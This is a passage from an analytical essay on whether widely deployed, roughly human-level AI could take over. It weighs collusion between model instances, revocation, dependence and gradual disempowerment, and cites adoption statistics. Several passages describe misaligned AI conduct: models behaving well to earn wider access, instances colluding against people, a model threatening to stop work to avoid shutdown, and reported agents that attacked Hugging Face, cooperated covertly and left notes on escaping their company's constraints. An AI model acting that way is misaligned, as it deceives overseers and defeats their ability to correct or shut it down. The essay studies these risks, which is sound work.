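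Defences might also matter against a very capable system. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that checks by DNA-synthesis laboratories and far better cybersecurity would make the world a little more secure against rogue superintelligences. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

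### Taking access back

If the AI is only as capable as people, its opponents match its skill and have the law on their side. Suppose the supplier's finance director notices the invoices for 4,900 euros. She can cancel the model's access to the payment system, ask the bank to freeze the accounts that received the money, and call the police. The model can't call the police on her, and although it might be able to delay or mislead her, it has no special advantage at either. Every institution she turns to will treat the money as the supplier's. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise assumes that people would use their own power to disable or correct misaligned AGIs, which gives the AGIs a reason to disempower people first.

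I'd be tempted to call this decisive for one deployment, and it is close to that.

This argument is weaker when the model is deployed in ten thousand places at once. The finance director acted because she noticed something, but she would have nothing to notice if the model behaved well until it was ready. Karnofsky also points out that equal skill doesn't mean equal numbers. People who discovered the problem at one firm would have the legal right to switch the model off everywhere, but to do so in time they would have to work out where else the problem existed and agree to act.

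The prospect of a contest between people and a superintelligence could itself be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it became superintelligent. People might therefore fear that an AI was about to become too powerful to stop, while the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

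### A short window

Even if wide deployment could make a human-level AI dangerous, the danger might not last long. If AI improves fast enough, a much more capable system will soon replace the human-level one, and what the weaker system could have done will no longer matter.

Bostrom gives real weight to a moderate or fast takeoff, in which a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide, though Miles Brundage's *Superintelligence review* quotes him as saying that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that by default there won't be time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of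 AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is evidence only of what AI researchers expect.

Sceptics expect slower change because of the same practical delays that could hold up Karnofsky's copies. If they are right, human-level AI could work for years in banks and ministries before anything much more capable arrived, and wide deployment would matter more. The delays would also slow the adoption of human-level AI, though less for software that firms have already connected to their systems. The period that matters here runs from when widely deployed models have roughly human-level skill at whatever a takeover requires until a superintelligence could take over without them. This is narrower than the whole period of wide deployment, which began when ChatGPT reached the public in 2022.

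### The least capable AI that could succeed

Sotala's question of how capable an AI must be to take over matters even to people who expect superintelligence. If models improve step by step, and misaligned ones try to take over as soon as they can win, the first to succeed will be roughly the least capable model that could. Wide deployment may lower the level of ability it needs.

Suppose that a developer releases a slightly better model every six months, and that the eighth could take over from a locked laboratory, while the fifth could do so only if thousands of organisations were using it. Wide deployment would then bring the danger forward by three releases, or eighteen months. That time could matter a great deal if people would otherwise have used it to learn how to detect misalignment. Someone who agrees with Bostrom about the eighth model can still have good reason to worry about how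 widely the fifth is deployed.

The argument fails if progress comes in jumps. If the developer goes straight from the fourth model's level to the ninth's, no model falls in the range where success depends on how widely the model is deployed. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such leaps entirely plausible. Moderately good training and monitoring could have a similar effect. They might stop the fifth, sixth and seventh models from making a credible attempt but fail to stop the tenth, which would then win by a wide margin regardless of where people had deployed it.

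A misaligned model also has to decide when to act. Cotra's Alex waits because its odds keep improving. A model that expects its developer to replace it with a successor that has different goals can't wait as long, and may try while its chances are still poor. Wide deployment also affects the timing, because it gives people more opportunities to catch the model. If it misbehaves once in a million conversations, a laboratory that runs a thousand tests will probably miss it, but users who hold ten million conversations a day will see it about ten times daily. So the wide deployment that lets a weaker model succeed may also expose it before it tries, unless it is capable enough to behave perfectly until then.

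## The case that access without coordination gives little power

Some people accept that one model may soon work inside most large organisations but still don't expect a takeover. They point out that the bank, the ministry and the supplier in the earlier example each gave access to a different instance. Together the instances have a lot of access, but perhaps nobody can use all of it in a coordinated way.

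Their argument has four premises. In what follows, a *principal* is the person or organisation that an instance works for.

1. Each instance sees only its own task.
2. Its permissions are local. The bank's instance can change the bank's software but nothing at the ministry.
3. Different instances serve rival principals, such as two banks that compete for the same customers.
4. People can revoke an instance's access.

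They conclude that no agent has the power of all the instances' combined access. If the first two premises hold, no instance can use the access that others have. Rivalry between principals gives instances some reason to obstruct one another, and revoking an instance's access limits how long it could misuse it.

An instance that sees only its own task might still guess what other copies of the model would do and act on that guess. The conclusion follows only if instances can't coordinate this way, and none of the four premises establishes that they can't.

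### A thousand clerks

Suppose a bank employs a thousand clerks, and each controls one account containing 50,000 euros. Together they control 50 million euros, enough to buy a medium-sized company. If all the clerks are dishonest but each keeps it secret, the bank suffers a thousand separate thefts. One clerk buys a car and another pays off a gambling debt. The bank may lose all 50 million euros without any of the clerks acquiring a company.

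*Total access* is everything that a set of agents can reach. The *power held by an agent* is what one agent, or a group acting on one plan, can choose to bring about. Here the total access is 50 million euros, but no clerk has power over more than 50,000 euros. To turn the total into power, the clerks would have to find out about one another, agree on what to buy and move the money into one place, and the bank could notice at each step.

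The example also shows two weaknesses in the argument. First, damage adds up without coordination, so a thousand separate thefts can ruin a bank as thoroughly as one joint theft. Second, clerks rarely have equal access, and one who controls the system that every payment passes through has a great deal of power alone. The argument therefore does little to rule out danger from a single AI instance in a highly critical position.

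### Why numbers and variety make collusion harder

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, develops this position furthest. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translating, designing or checking designs, and he rejects the common assumption that a collection of intelligent systems amounts to one large agent. That assumption ignores the possibility that someone dealing with several agents can consult one and then ask its competitor.

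Drexler compares a world full of AI services to an economy, which gathers resources and keeps itself going but has no will and should not be expected to carry out a plan. He does not claim that such a world would be safe. Services could interact in harmful ways that nobody intended, and he calls the accidental emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern.

Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile. He is discussing systems that answer questions. People might want to use one very capable system to check another's answers, and the usual objection is that the two would collude. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It gets harder as the actors become more numerous and differ more in their knowledge, roles and aims. Drexler quotes the researcher Paul Christiano,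 who observed in 2015 that nobody had given an explicit argument that collusion would be robust.

Developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that make collusion hard. They get better answers if several different systems propose solutions and others compete to find faults, and more stable results if they run a fixed copy that starts each task with no memory of the last. Drexler restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which also includes limits on communication as an obstacle to collusion.

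One model deployed in ten thousand organisations meets some of these conditions and fails others.

| What makes collusion harder, according to Drexler | One model in ten thousand organisations |
|---|---|
| Many actors | Yes, if each instance counts as a separate actor |
| The plan fails unless everyone joins | Partly: one instance could raise the alarm, but a takeover may not need them all |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Mostly no: the instances have different instructions but the same training |
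| Limited communication | Depends on what each organisation has connected |
| One-off decisions that other actors can't see | Partly: instances rarely see across organisations, but many work on long tasks |
| No common knowledge of the situation | Doubtful: an instance that can read the news can learn how widely firms use the model |

The shared training matters most, because it can cancel the effect of having many instances. Suppose a plot fails if any instance reports it, and each instance independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so. With 1,000 instances, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 10,000 instances, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. But if the instances are so alike that either all of them report the plot or none does, the chance of silence is 99.9% however many there are. Real instances would fall between these two cases, since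 they share dispositions but meet different situations.

When Drexler posted the argument online in 2022, one reader objected that copies might have no reason to betray one another. Drexler agreed that copies can give matching, deceptive answers, and said that for some purposes a designer should treat any number of them as one source. But he thought some obstacles to coordination would remain. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared information, and copies without a shared clock can't time a joint action. He added that many jobs call for systems that aren't copies, because a critic is most useful when it differs from the system it criticises.

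Drexler also stressed that he was claiming only that some arrangement exists in which very capable AIs wouldn't collude, which is enough to refute the view that collusion is inevitable. Someone who doubts the footprint claim also has to show that existing deployments are like that arrangement. Nobody designed the overall pattern of deployments across banks, ministries and suppliers, and nobody checks whether the instances in it are different enough to prevent collusion.

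### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the 2022 post with an example of twenty AIs, each far more intelligent than people. If all of them can do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect people to prevent them from cooperating. Each AI could model how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if enough of them probably would. People couldn't take part, because they can't predict the AIs well enough for the AIs to make a conditional bargain with them.

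AIs don't need to want the same things to side with each other against people. Another participant in the discussion argued that AIs with unrelated goals would be rivals for control of the future, so they would have no more reason to side with each other than with people. A simple example illustrates a different participant's reply. Suppose two AIs want quite different futures, and each values having control at 1 and anything else at 0. If people switch both off, each gets 0. If the AIs defeat people together and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss.

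The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that one AI helps people against the other. The participant who had called the AIs rivals pointed out that with three parties, any two can form an alliance. Whether an AI would side with people depends on what they could offer it and whether it would believe them. If people could credibly promise an AI 0.6 for informing on the other, the coin toss would no longer be the better deal.

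Yudkowsky conceded that he could believe developers might get "relatively cognitively weak" general AIs into a state of noncooperation. He doubted that this would help for long, and asked what people would do with those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people should use them to build defences. He argued that systems good at engineering, planning and simulated attacks could help people secure the world before a stronger system arrived, and that whatever the stronger system planned would then have little effect.

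Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thought a set of AIs that spied on one another would be more dangerous to build than one AI that thought only about a narrow engineering problem, though he considered that very dangerous too. To catch each other lying, the AIs have to become good at thinking about minds and deception, which are the skills they would need to plot. This is a real drawback of Drexler's approach, though companies already give AI systems plenty of practice at reasoning about people.

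His concession matters more for the footprint claim than for his dispute with Drexler. The middle version of the claim is about models of roughly human-level ability, so their disagreement over superintelligent systems has little bearing on it. Both men think people could keep relatively weak models from cooperating, and human-level models may count as relatively weak. But neither says that human-level models would fail to cooperate if nobody tried to stop them.

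### What institutions permit

Drexler's argument is about what AI systems would do to one another, while another argument for the same position is about the institutions that decide what an AI may do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming actors in their own right. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of.

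They argue that debates about AI risk focus too much on intelligence, when what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have far more power than their ancestors did thousands of years ago, though their brains are much the same, because they have better technology and institutions. By the same reasoning, a more intelligent model isn't automatically more powerful. It gains power when a hospital lets it prescribe or a bank lets it move money, and laws, insurers and cautious managers constrain those decisions.

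Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect organisations to try an AI on minor work, where a system that misread its instructions would fail, before giving it anything important. They would also borrow methods that engineers already use to control unreliable or hostile components, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting a program's access to what its task requires. Neither the trials nor the controls require making the model less intelligent.

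This is a good argument about incompetent models but a less convincing one about deceptive models. A supplier might let a model approve invoices under 500 euros, find no problems for a year and raise the limit to 5,000. If the model is merely careless, the year of small invoices will probably reveal it. But a model that behaves well in order to get the higher limit, as Cotra's Alex would, should produce the same clean record as a trustworthy one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem to work on during development and after deployment. Perhaps it is, but then the safety of the arrangement depends on solving that problem as well as on the institutions' caution.

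In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor kept to their general position. They answer a writer who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies may release. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks, and they discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for that. The essay came out before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, so it isn't evidence of how they would interpret that incident.

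The incident could support either side. The agents reached systems that no institution had permitted them to use, which counts against the theory that power comes mainly from permission. But Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited. The agents gained access without gaining anything like control of the company.

### From wide influence to a permanent outcome

A takeover has to last. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint dated 8 October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask what someone would have to show before concluding that AI could cause a permanent disaster. They consider three such disasters: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and, closest to a takeover, a permanent loss of people's influence over their future.

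Critics of the footprint claim accept much of what its supporters say. They agree that a fairly limited system can become important through wide use or a critical job, but they don't think this shows that a moderately capable system could bring about a permanent outcome. To show that, someone has to describe a route to the outcome and explain why safeguards wouldn't block it and why the surviving people and institutions couldn't undo the result.

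Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible route in five steps: an AI-related failure has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails too. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next. If a model introduced a fault into ten thousand companies' software, that would be good evidence that effects can spread, but little evidence about whether people could repair the software.

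They also warn against relying on the number of copies. An extra copy is useful only if it has the local information, tools and permissions its job requires, so Karnofsky's 300 million copies would not automatically be 300 million well-placed workers. They note the opposite danger that, because copies share weaknesses, one flaw can cause trouble in many places at once.

Part of their reasoning can be written as a one-line probability formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E a permanent outcome, and Q the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if C happens.

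P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 98% (both numbers are invented). The first term is then 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. If wider deployment doubled the chance of a catastrophe, the term would rise only to 0.4%. So even strong evidence that a widely deployed model could do enormous damage may be only weak evidence about permanent loss.

This reassurance depends on Q staying the same, and it would be unwise to assume that it will. Sienicki and Sienicki note that prevention and recovery may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. If the widely deployed model also ran the systems that people would need for rebuilding, deploying it more widely could lower Q as well as raise the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were 20% and Q were 80%, the first term would be 4%, twenty times the original figure.

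Their framework contains no estimates. It puts the burden of proof on people who predict a permanent outcome, which is reasonable for a claim that large, but nobody has ruled out every route to one. The second term covers outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, including a gradual loss of human influence, and an argument about scattered instances doesn't show that this term is small.

### Which premises are weakening

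The argument depends on separate memory, narrow permissions and rival vendors, all of which developers and integrators choose and could change next year.

Separate memory is weakening fastest. In 2019, Drexler could treat a fixed copy with no memory of earlier tasks as the natural design. Developers now often let agents keep notes and pass messages, because an agent can't finish a week-long task if it forgets its earlier work. Agents also do some of this without permission. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation*, the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack communicated and collaborated without people noticing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints.

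These cases arose inside one company's systems. They are evidence against assuming that instances in the same organisation will stay separate, but much weaker evidence about the instances at the bank and the ministry, which share neither a message board nor a disk.

Operators have an incentive to widen narrow permissions because doing so saves time. The supplier's staff would have less work if the model could pay larger invoices, and they will probably raise the limit after a year without problems. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that operators may grant broad access because it is convenient, and that the restrictions at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence about later ones. This incentive is not equally strong in every deployment; a bank, for example, has good reason to keep requiring a human signature on very large transfers.

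Even narrow permissions can have wide effects. If the bank's instance may only suggest code, and a contractor copies that code into software for forty other firms, a flaw in it will spread to systems the instance has no permission to touch. This adds to total access, but it wouldn't give the instance power over those firms, because the instance would still need a way to find out where the flaw had gone and then use it.

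Competition between vendors is holding up better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell rival models, and an organisation that distrusts one can hire another to check its work. But rival principals can still use the same model, as two competing banks might. Loyal instances would follow their banks' opposed instructions. A misaligned model, by assumption, doesn't share either bank's aims, so the banks' rivalry gives its copies no reason of their own to fight. The third premise therefore supports the argument much better when the principals use different models.

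Drexler's argument suggests that the supplier gains little diversity by using one copy of a model to approve invoices and another copy to audit them. An auditor from a different vendor would be harder to corrupt, though it might still miss things because companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods.

Revocation works well against one known instance, as with the supplier's invoices, but less well when people must first find out where else the problem exists. After the Hugging Face attack, the logs were so large and complicated that investigators had to use other AI models to read them. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, thought this analysis often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. Someone trying to stop an attack in progress would have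 less time than the investigators did, and might have to choose between switching everything off and trusting another model's summary.

Switching everything off is an option only if the organisation can work without the model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a firm can have the legal authority and technical means to disable a system but be unable to cope with the consequences. For example, a ministry that has dismissed the staff who answered its letters can revoke the model's access at any time, but it would then have no one to answer them. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping independent fallback systems and staff who still know the work, and rehearsing the switch to them.

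## The case that dependence is dangerous without any plan

A ministry that has dismissed the staff who answered its letters is in trouble whenever its model stops working, whether the cause is a hidden goal or a fault. Some researchers think that such dependence, spread across a whole society, could lead people to lose control of their future even if no AI plans to take it. The AI instances at a bank, a ministry and a supplier wouldn't have to coordinate for this to happen, and each might be doing roughly what its owner asked.

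### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Paul Christiano described an early version of this danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He tells two stories of catastrophe, one of slow decline and one of sudden collapse. In both, people use AI fairly widely but have found no reliable way to make it try to do what they want. He doubts that a catastrophe would follow the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise.

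In the slow decline, AI makes organisations much better at achieving whatever they can measure. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can score the answer quickly. If the ministry judges its model by how few people write back to complain, the model might learn to send replies so discouraging that people give up, which would improve the minister's figures.

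Christiano expects that for a while people will be able to correct bad measures once they notice them. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so they hand that job to AI as well, and it too pursues something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people who deploy an AI now often have to understand the work it will do, but that AI may take over this job too.

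The sudden collapse involves AIs that want influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well because people give more work to systems that do. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. As long as institutions work normally, these AIs gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Their incentives change when society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a *correlated automation failure*.

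A crisis would probably begin with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Imagine that an attack corrupts a bank's payment records. The bank's model freezes every transfer it can't verify. Customers' payments stop arriving, so a supplier's model halts deliveries. A hospital's purchasing system reacts to the shortage by ordering ten times what the hospital needs, and the systems at a thousand other hospitals do the same. Each system is reacting to conditions unlike those in its training, and its reactions push conditions even further from what the other systems were trained on. Frightened people add to the confusion.

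Up to this point, the scenario doesn't require any AI to want anything. But as institutions fall apart, AIs that want influence have more to gain from controlling what comes next than from obeying those institutions. These AIs also make the loss permanent. People have rebuilt after wars and famines, but here they would have to rebuild among AIs they probably couldn't get rid of. The scenario therefore involves misaligned AIs, but they don't need to conspire. They could each respond to the same collapse separately, as depositors empty a failing bank without coordinating.

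That makes it one of the better arguments for the strong version of the footprint claim, in which the instances never coordinate. It is less helpful on how intelligent the instances would have to be. The AIs Christiano describes understand the world in detail and can outwit the systems people build to catch them, which may take more than human-level ability. He also thinks that the faster AI improves, the less likely wide deployment becomes.

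People could lose control without an obvious disaster. As armies and police forces automate, leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens, and their attempts to fix this might fail in the same way. A commenter on Christiano's post thought his wording hid how much force this involves, since by then any effective army would consist of machines, and people couldn't defeat it even if united.

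Relying less on fragile automation would help, but Christiano warns that this could be very expensive. People would be more willing to pay for it after a frightening failure. If they are good at stopping small failures early, though, they may never experience a medium-sized one that frightens them.

### When institutions no longer need people

Christiano's stories depend on AIs that don't try to do what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if AIs do try to do what people want and make no coordinated attempt to gain power.

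They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions have needed people's participation. A factory owner has to offer wages that someone will accept. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse. A song or a political slogan spreads only if people repeat it. If AI can do these things better or more cheaply, economies, states and cultures can carry on without most people's cooperation, and people lose the influence they had from being needed.

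Tax shows how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. An insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices, so its competitors must do the same or lose customers. As other industries follow, total wages fall, and so does the income tax that pays for much of the state. The government makes up the difference by taxing AI companies. The finance minister then has less reason to fund schools and retraining, which now bring in little revenue, and more reason to fund power stations for data centres. The AI companies can also ask for lighter regulation, since the budget depends on them. Cheap electricity and lighter regulation make AI cheaper still, so more firms replace their staff and the state relies even less on taxing wages. Workers might once have stopped this by going on strike, but employers and governments that no longer need their work don't have to give in.

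*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, compares the result with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on their citizens' work. Such states have less reason to look after their people. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens. Norway, which also grew rich on oil, was a democracy long before it found any and remains one. Its example supports the paper's main recommendation, to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so.

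Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs also organise, protest and vote, which could slow the process or reverse it. They might do so early, because people act on what they expect. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI has replaced many workers.

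Jedlička is probably right that society wouldn't become irrelevant without resisting. This is only partly reassuring, because resistance works best while others still need the resisters' labour, and that is when people would have the least reason to resist. They would still have their votes after losing that leverage, and a majority that no longer earned wages would have an obvious reason to vote for a share of the AI companies' profits.

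A more optimistic post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, points out that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that powerful AI could help them respond unless it was severely misaligned. Handing decisions to AI might even be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Much would depend on whose instructions the AI followed. An AI that faithfully served the insurance company would help it replace its staff, and one that served the finance ministry would help it find revenue that didn't depend on voters.

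People may start to lose influence while they still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects people's values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want while still being credited to a person.

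People could also lose the ability to take the work back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people need practice to learn and forget what they don't use. They keep their skills until the AI's capability passes a threshold, about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then quickly become dependent. Occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI helps too, and preserves most of their ability. These numbers are predictions that still need testing, but people do forget skills they stop using, such as a language.

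None of this requires superintelligence, though it does require AI that can outperform people at most jobs. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence need not end in disempowerment, let alone permanent disempowerment. The tax loop is a reason to expect people to lose influence, but a much weaker reason to think they could never get it back.

### Living on a powder keg

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues in November 2025. The paper describes a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI has, or could get without help, enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. It compares this state to sitting on a powder keg.

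The trigger could be misalignment or a *pure malfunction*, in which a system fails without having a wrong goal. The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had a fault of this kind. When users asked about one very rare string of letters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. This was harmless in a program that only wrote text, but a similar fault in a system that controlled a power grid might do harm. Malfunctions are especially dangerous in complex settings where people have little time to respond, because one failure can set off others, as in the collapse Christiano describes.

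Stix and colleagues conclude that solving alignment wouldn't make a state of vulnerability safe, because an aligned system can still malfunction. They think it highly unlikely that society could live in such a state indefinitely without losing control, and they call every deployment in it a roll of the dice. Whether loss of control becomes likely over time depends on how the yearly risk changes. A 1% chance each year compounds to about 63% over a century, but if the chance started at 1% and people halved it every year, the total would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues recommend layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning to prevent loss of control, so they don't regard the outcome as fixed.

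They distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how much damage an event causes and how hard it is to stop:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm that people can easily contain. One example is a coding AI that deleted a company's database after the user had told it to change nothing.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. An AI might escalate a war, or people might have to shut down critical servers to stop it.
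- *Strict loss of control* causes the greatest possible damage and is permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. Eight were bounded, and the other four were strict and ended in extinction.

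The scale relies on economic damage, so it suits Christiano's collapse much better than the decline Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy might grow every year while people lose their say in it. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their report because it is so uncertain. That is reasonable for a guide to emergencies, but it means a low score on their scale doesn't rule out a permanent loss of human influence.

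### Whether a misaligned model gains anything

A faulty controller could black out a country without trying to govern it. Much of the danger from dependence is similarly passive, in that people lose control without any AI gaining it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single one causing it.

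The main objection to citing such scenarios in support of the footprint claim is that they don't show what a misaligned model could achieve. In the tax loop, for example, power passes to AI companies and officials, or perhaps to nobody. The objection holds for the tax loop, pure malfunctions and Christiano's slow decline, but not for his sudden collapse, in which some AIs end up with power.

Supporters of the footprint claim can reply that dependence makes it disruptive to switch a model off. Any misaligned model would benefit from this, even if it had done nothing to create the dependence.

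A simple calculation shows how. Let *p* be the chance that the ministry's model is misaligned and will cause harm *H* unless someone switches it off, and let *C* be the cost of switching it off. An official who weighs only these things should switch it off when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

Suppose the harm would be 100 million euros. If the ministry still has trained staff and could do without the model for 1 million, the official should stop the model once they think harm is 1% likely. If the ministry has dismissed those staff and stopping the model would cost 30 million, the official should wait until they think harm is 30% likely. A sensible official would therefore tolerate much stronger suspicion before stopping the model.

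Real organisations might wait even longer. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI runs in corporate data centres and that companies don't like to turn off their revenue streams. Also, if ten thousand organisations use the model, each one that stops bears the full loss from stopping while most of the benefit goes to everyone else, so each would prefer the others to go first.

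Habit may matter too. A post on Springer Nature Communities argues that regular use makes operators less able to tolerate a system's absence. It cites a survey of 301 American adults and a study that followed 234 students in Singapore, in which habitual use predicted growing attachment to the AI. These findings are weak evidence of how an official would decide whether to shut down a payment system.

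But dependence gives a model only limited protection. If the harm is the loss of human control over the future, *H* is so large that even a small suspicion justifies a shutdown that would do enormous damage. So dependence protects a model best while the model looks like a modest threat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Dependence can easily put shutdown in the first category. It would make shutdown practically impossible only if people needed the model so badly that losing it would be about as bad as leaving it in charge.

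An institution can also depend on AI without depending on any one model. If the ministry can switch to another company's model by the next morning, it loses only a day's letters, however few staff it has left. A misaligned model is much better protected if replacing it takes months, or if the replacement is likely to have the same flaw.

A model could try to use dependence as bargaining power by threatening to stop work. The threat would reveal that the model was misaligned, leaving the official in no doubt about *p*. The ministry might still give in for a time, as some hospitals have paid criminals to unlock their computers, but it would start looking for a way to manage without the model. An instance that acted alone could threaten only the organisation that used it.

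Dependence, then, mostly gives a misaligned model time. That is valuable to a model like Cotra's Alex, whose odds improve as it waits. It also supports the weak version of the footprint claim, because a model that people hesitate to switch off needs less skill to avoid being caught in time. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AIs are likely to end up in control of important parts of the economy and infrastructure, which they could then commandeer. A human-level model in the same position would have the access and some extra time, but to take over, it would still have to keep control of the power grid once the engineers knew what it was doing.

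## How much access deployed models have

The bank, the ministry and the supplier are invented, so arguments that use them are only as strong as the examples are realistic. By late 2026, companies and statistical offices had published plenty about how many people and firms use AI, but much less about what the models can access, what they may do without asking, and how much depends on the models' work.

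### How many places use AI

OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In February, Bengio and colleagues had put the weekly users of all the leading AI systems at 700 million or more. They also described adoption as very uneven, with over half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

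User counts reveal little about how much access models have, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe gives it access only to the question. The share of firms that use AI is a better guide, and the US Census Bureau surveys this every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results for all US businesses, of which 17.3% had used AI in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Large firms use it more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

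Older figures from this survey are much lower, largely because the question was narrower. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now asks about AI used in any business function. About 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Comparisons may soon get harder again because, following an executive order, the survey has asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026. All these figures come from the earlier wordings, which gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm could truthfully say yes without using a language model.

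Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of their business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. According to a National Academies summary of the survey, 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had done so for only a small number of tasks.

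*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a far higher share than the Census Bureau reports, perhaps partly because the Bureau includes so many tiny firms and asks only about the previous two weeks. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. If a model were running much of a company, its executives would probably notice some effect.

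Workers often start using AI before their employers have a plan for it. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) describes a survey in which the share of US workers who used generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025. Many of them presumably paste text into a chatbot and copy out the answer. The model then receives some of the firm's information and influences what the worker writes, but it can't access the firm's systems.

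### What agents can reach

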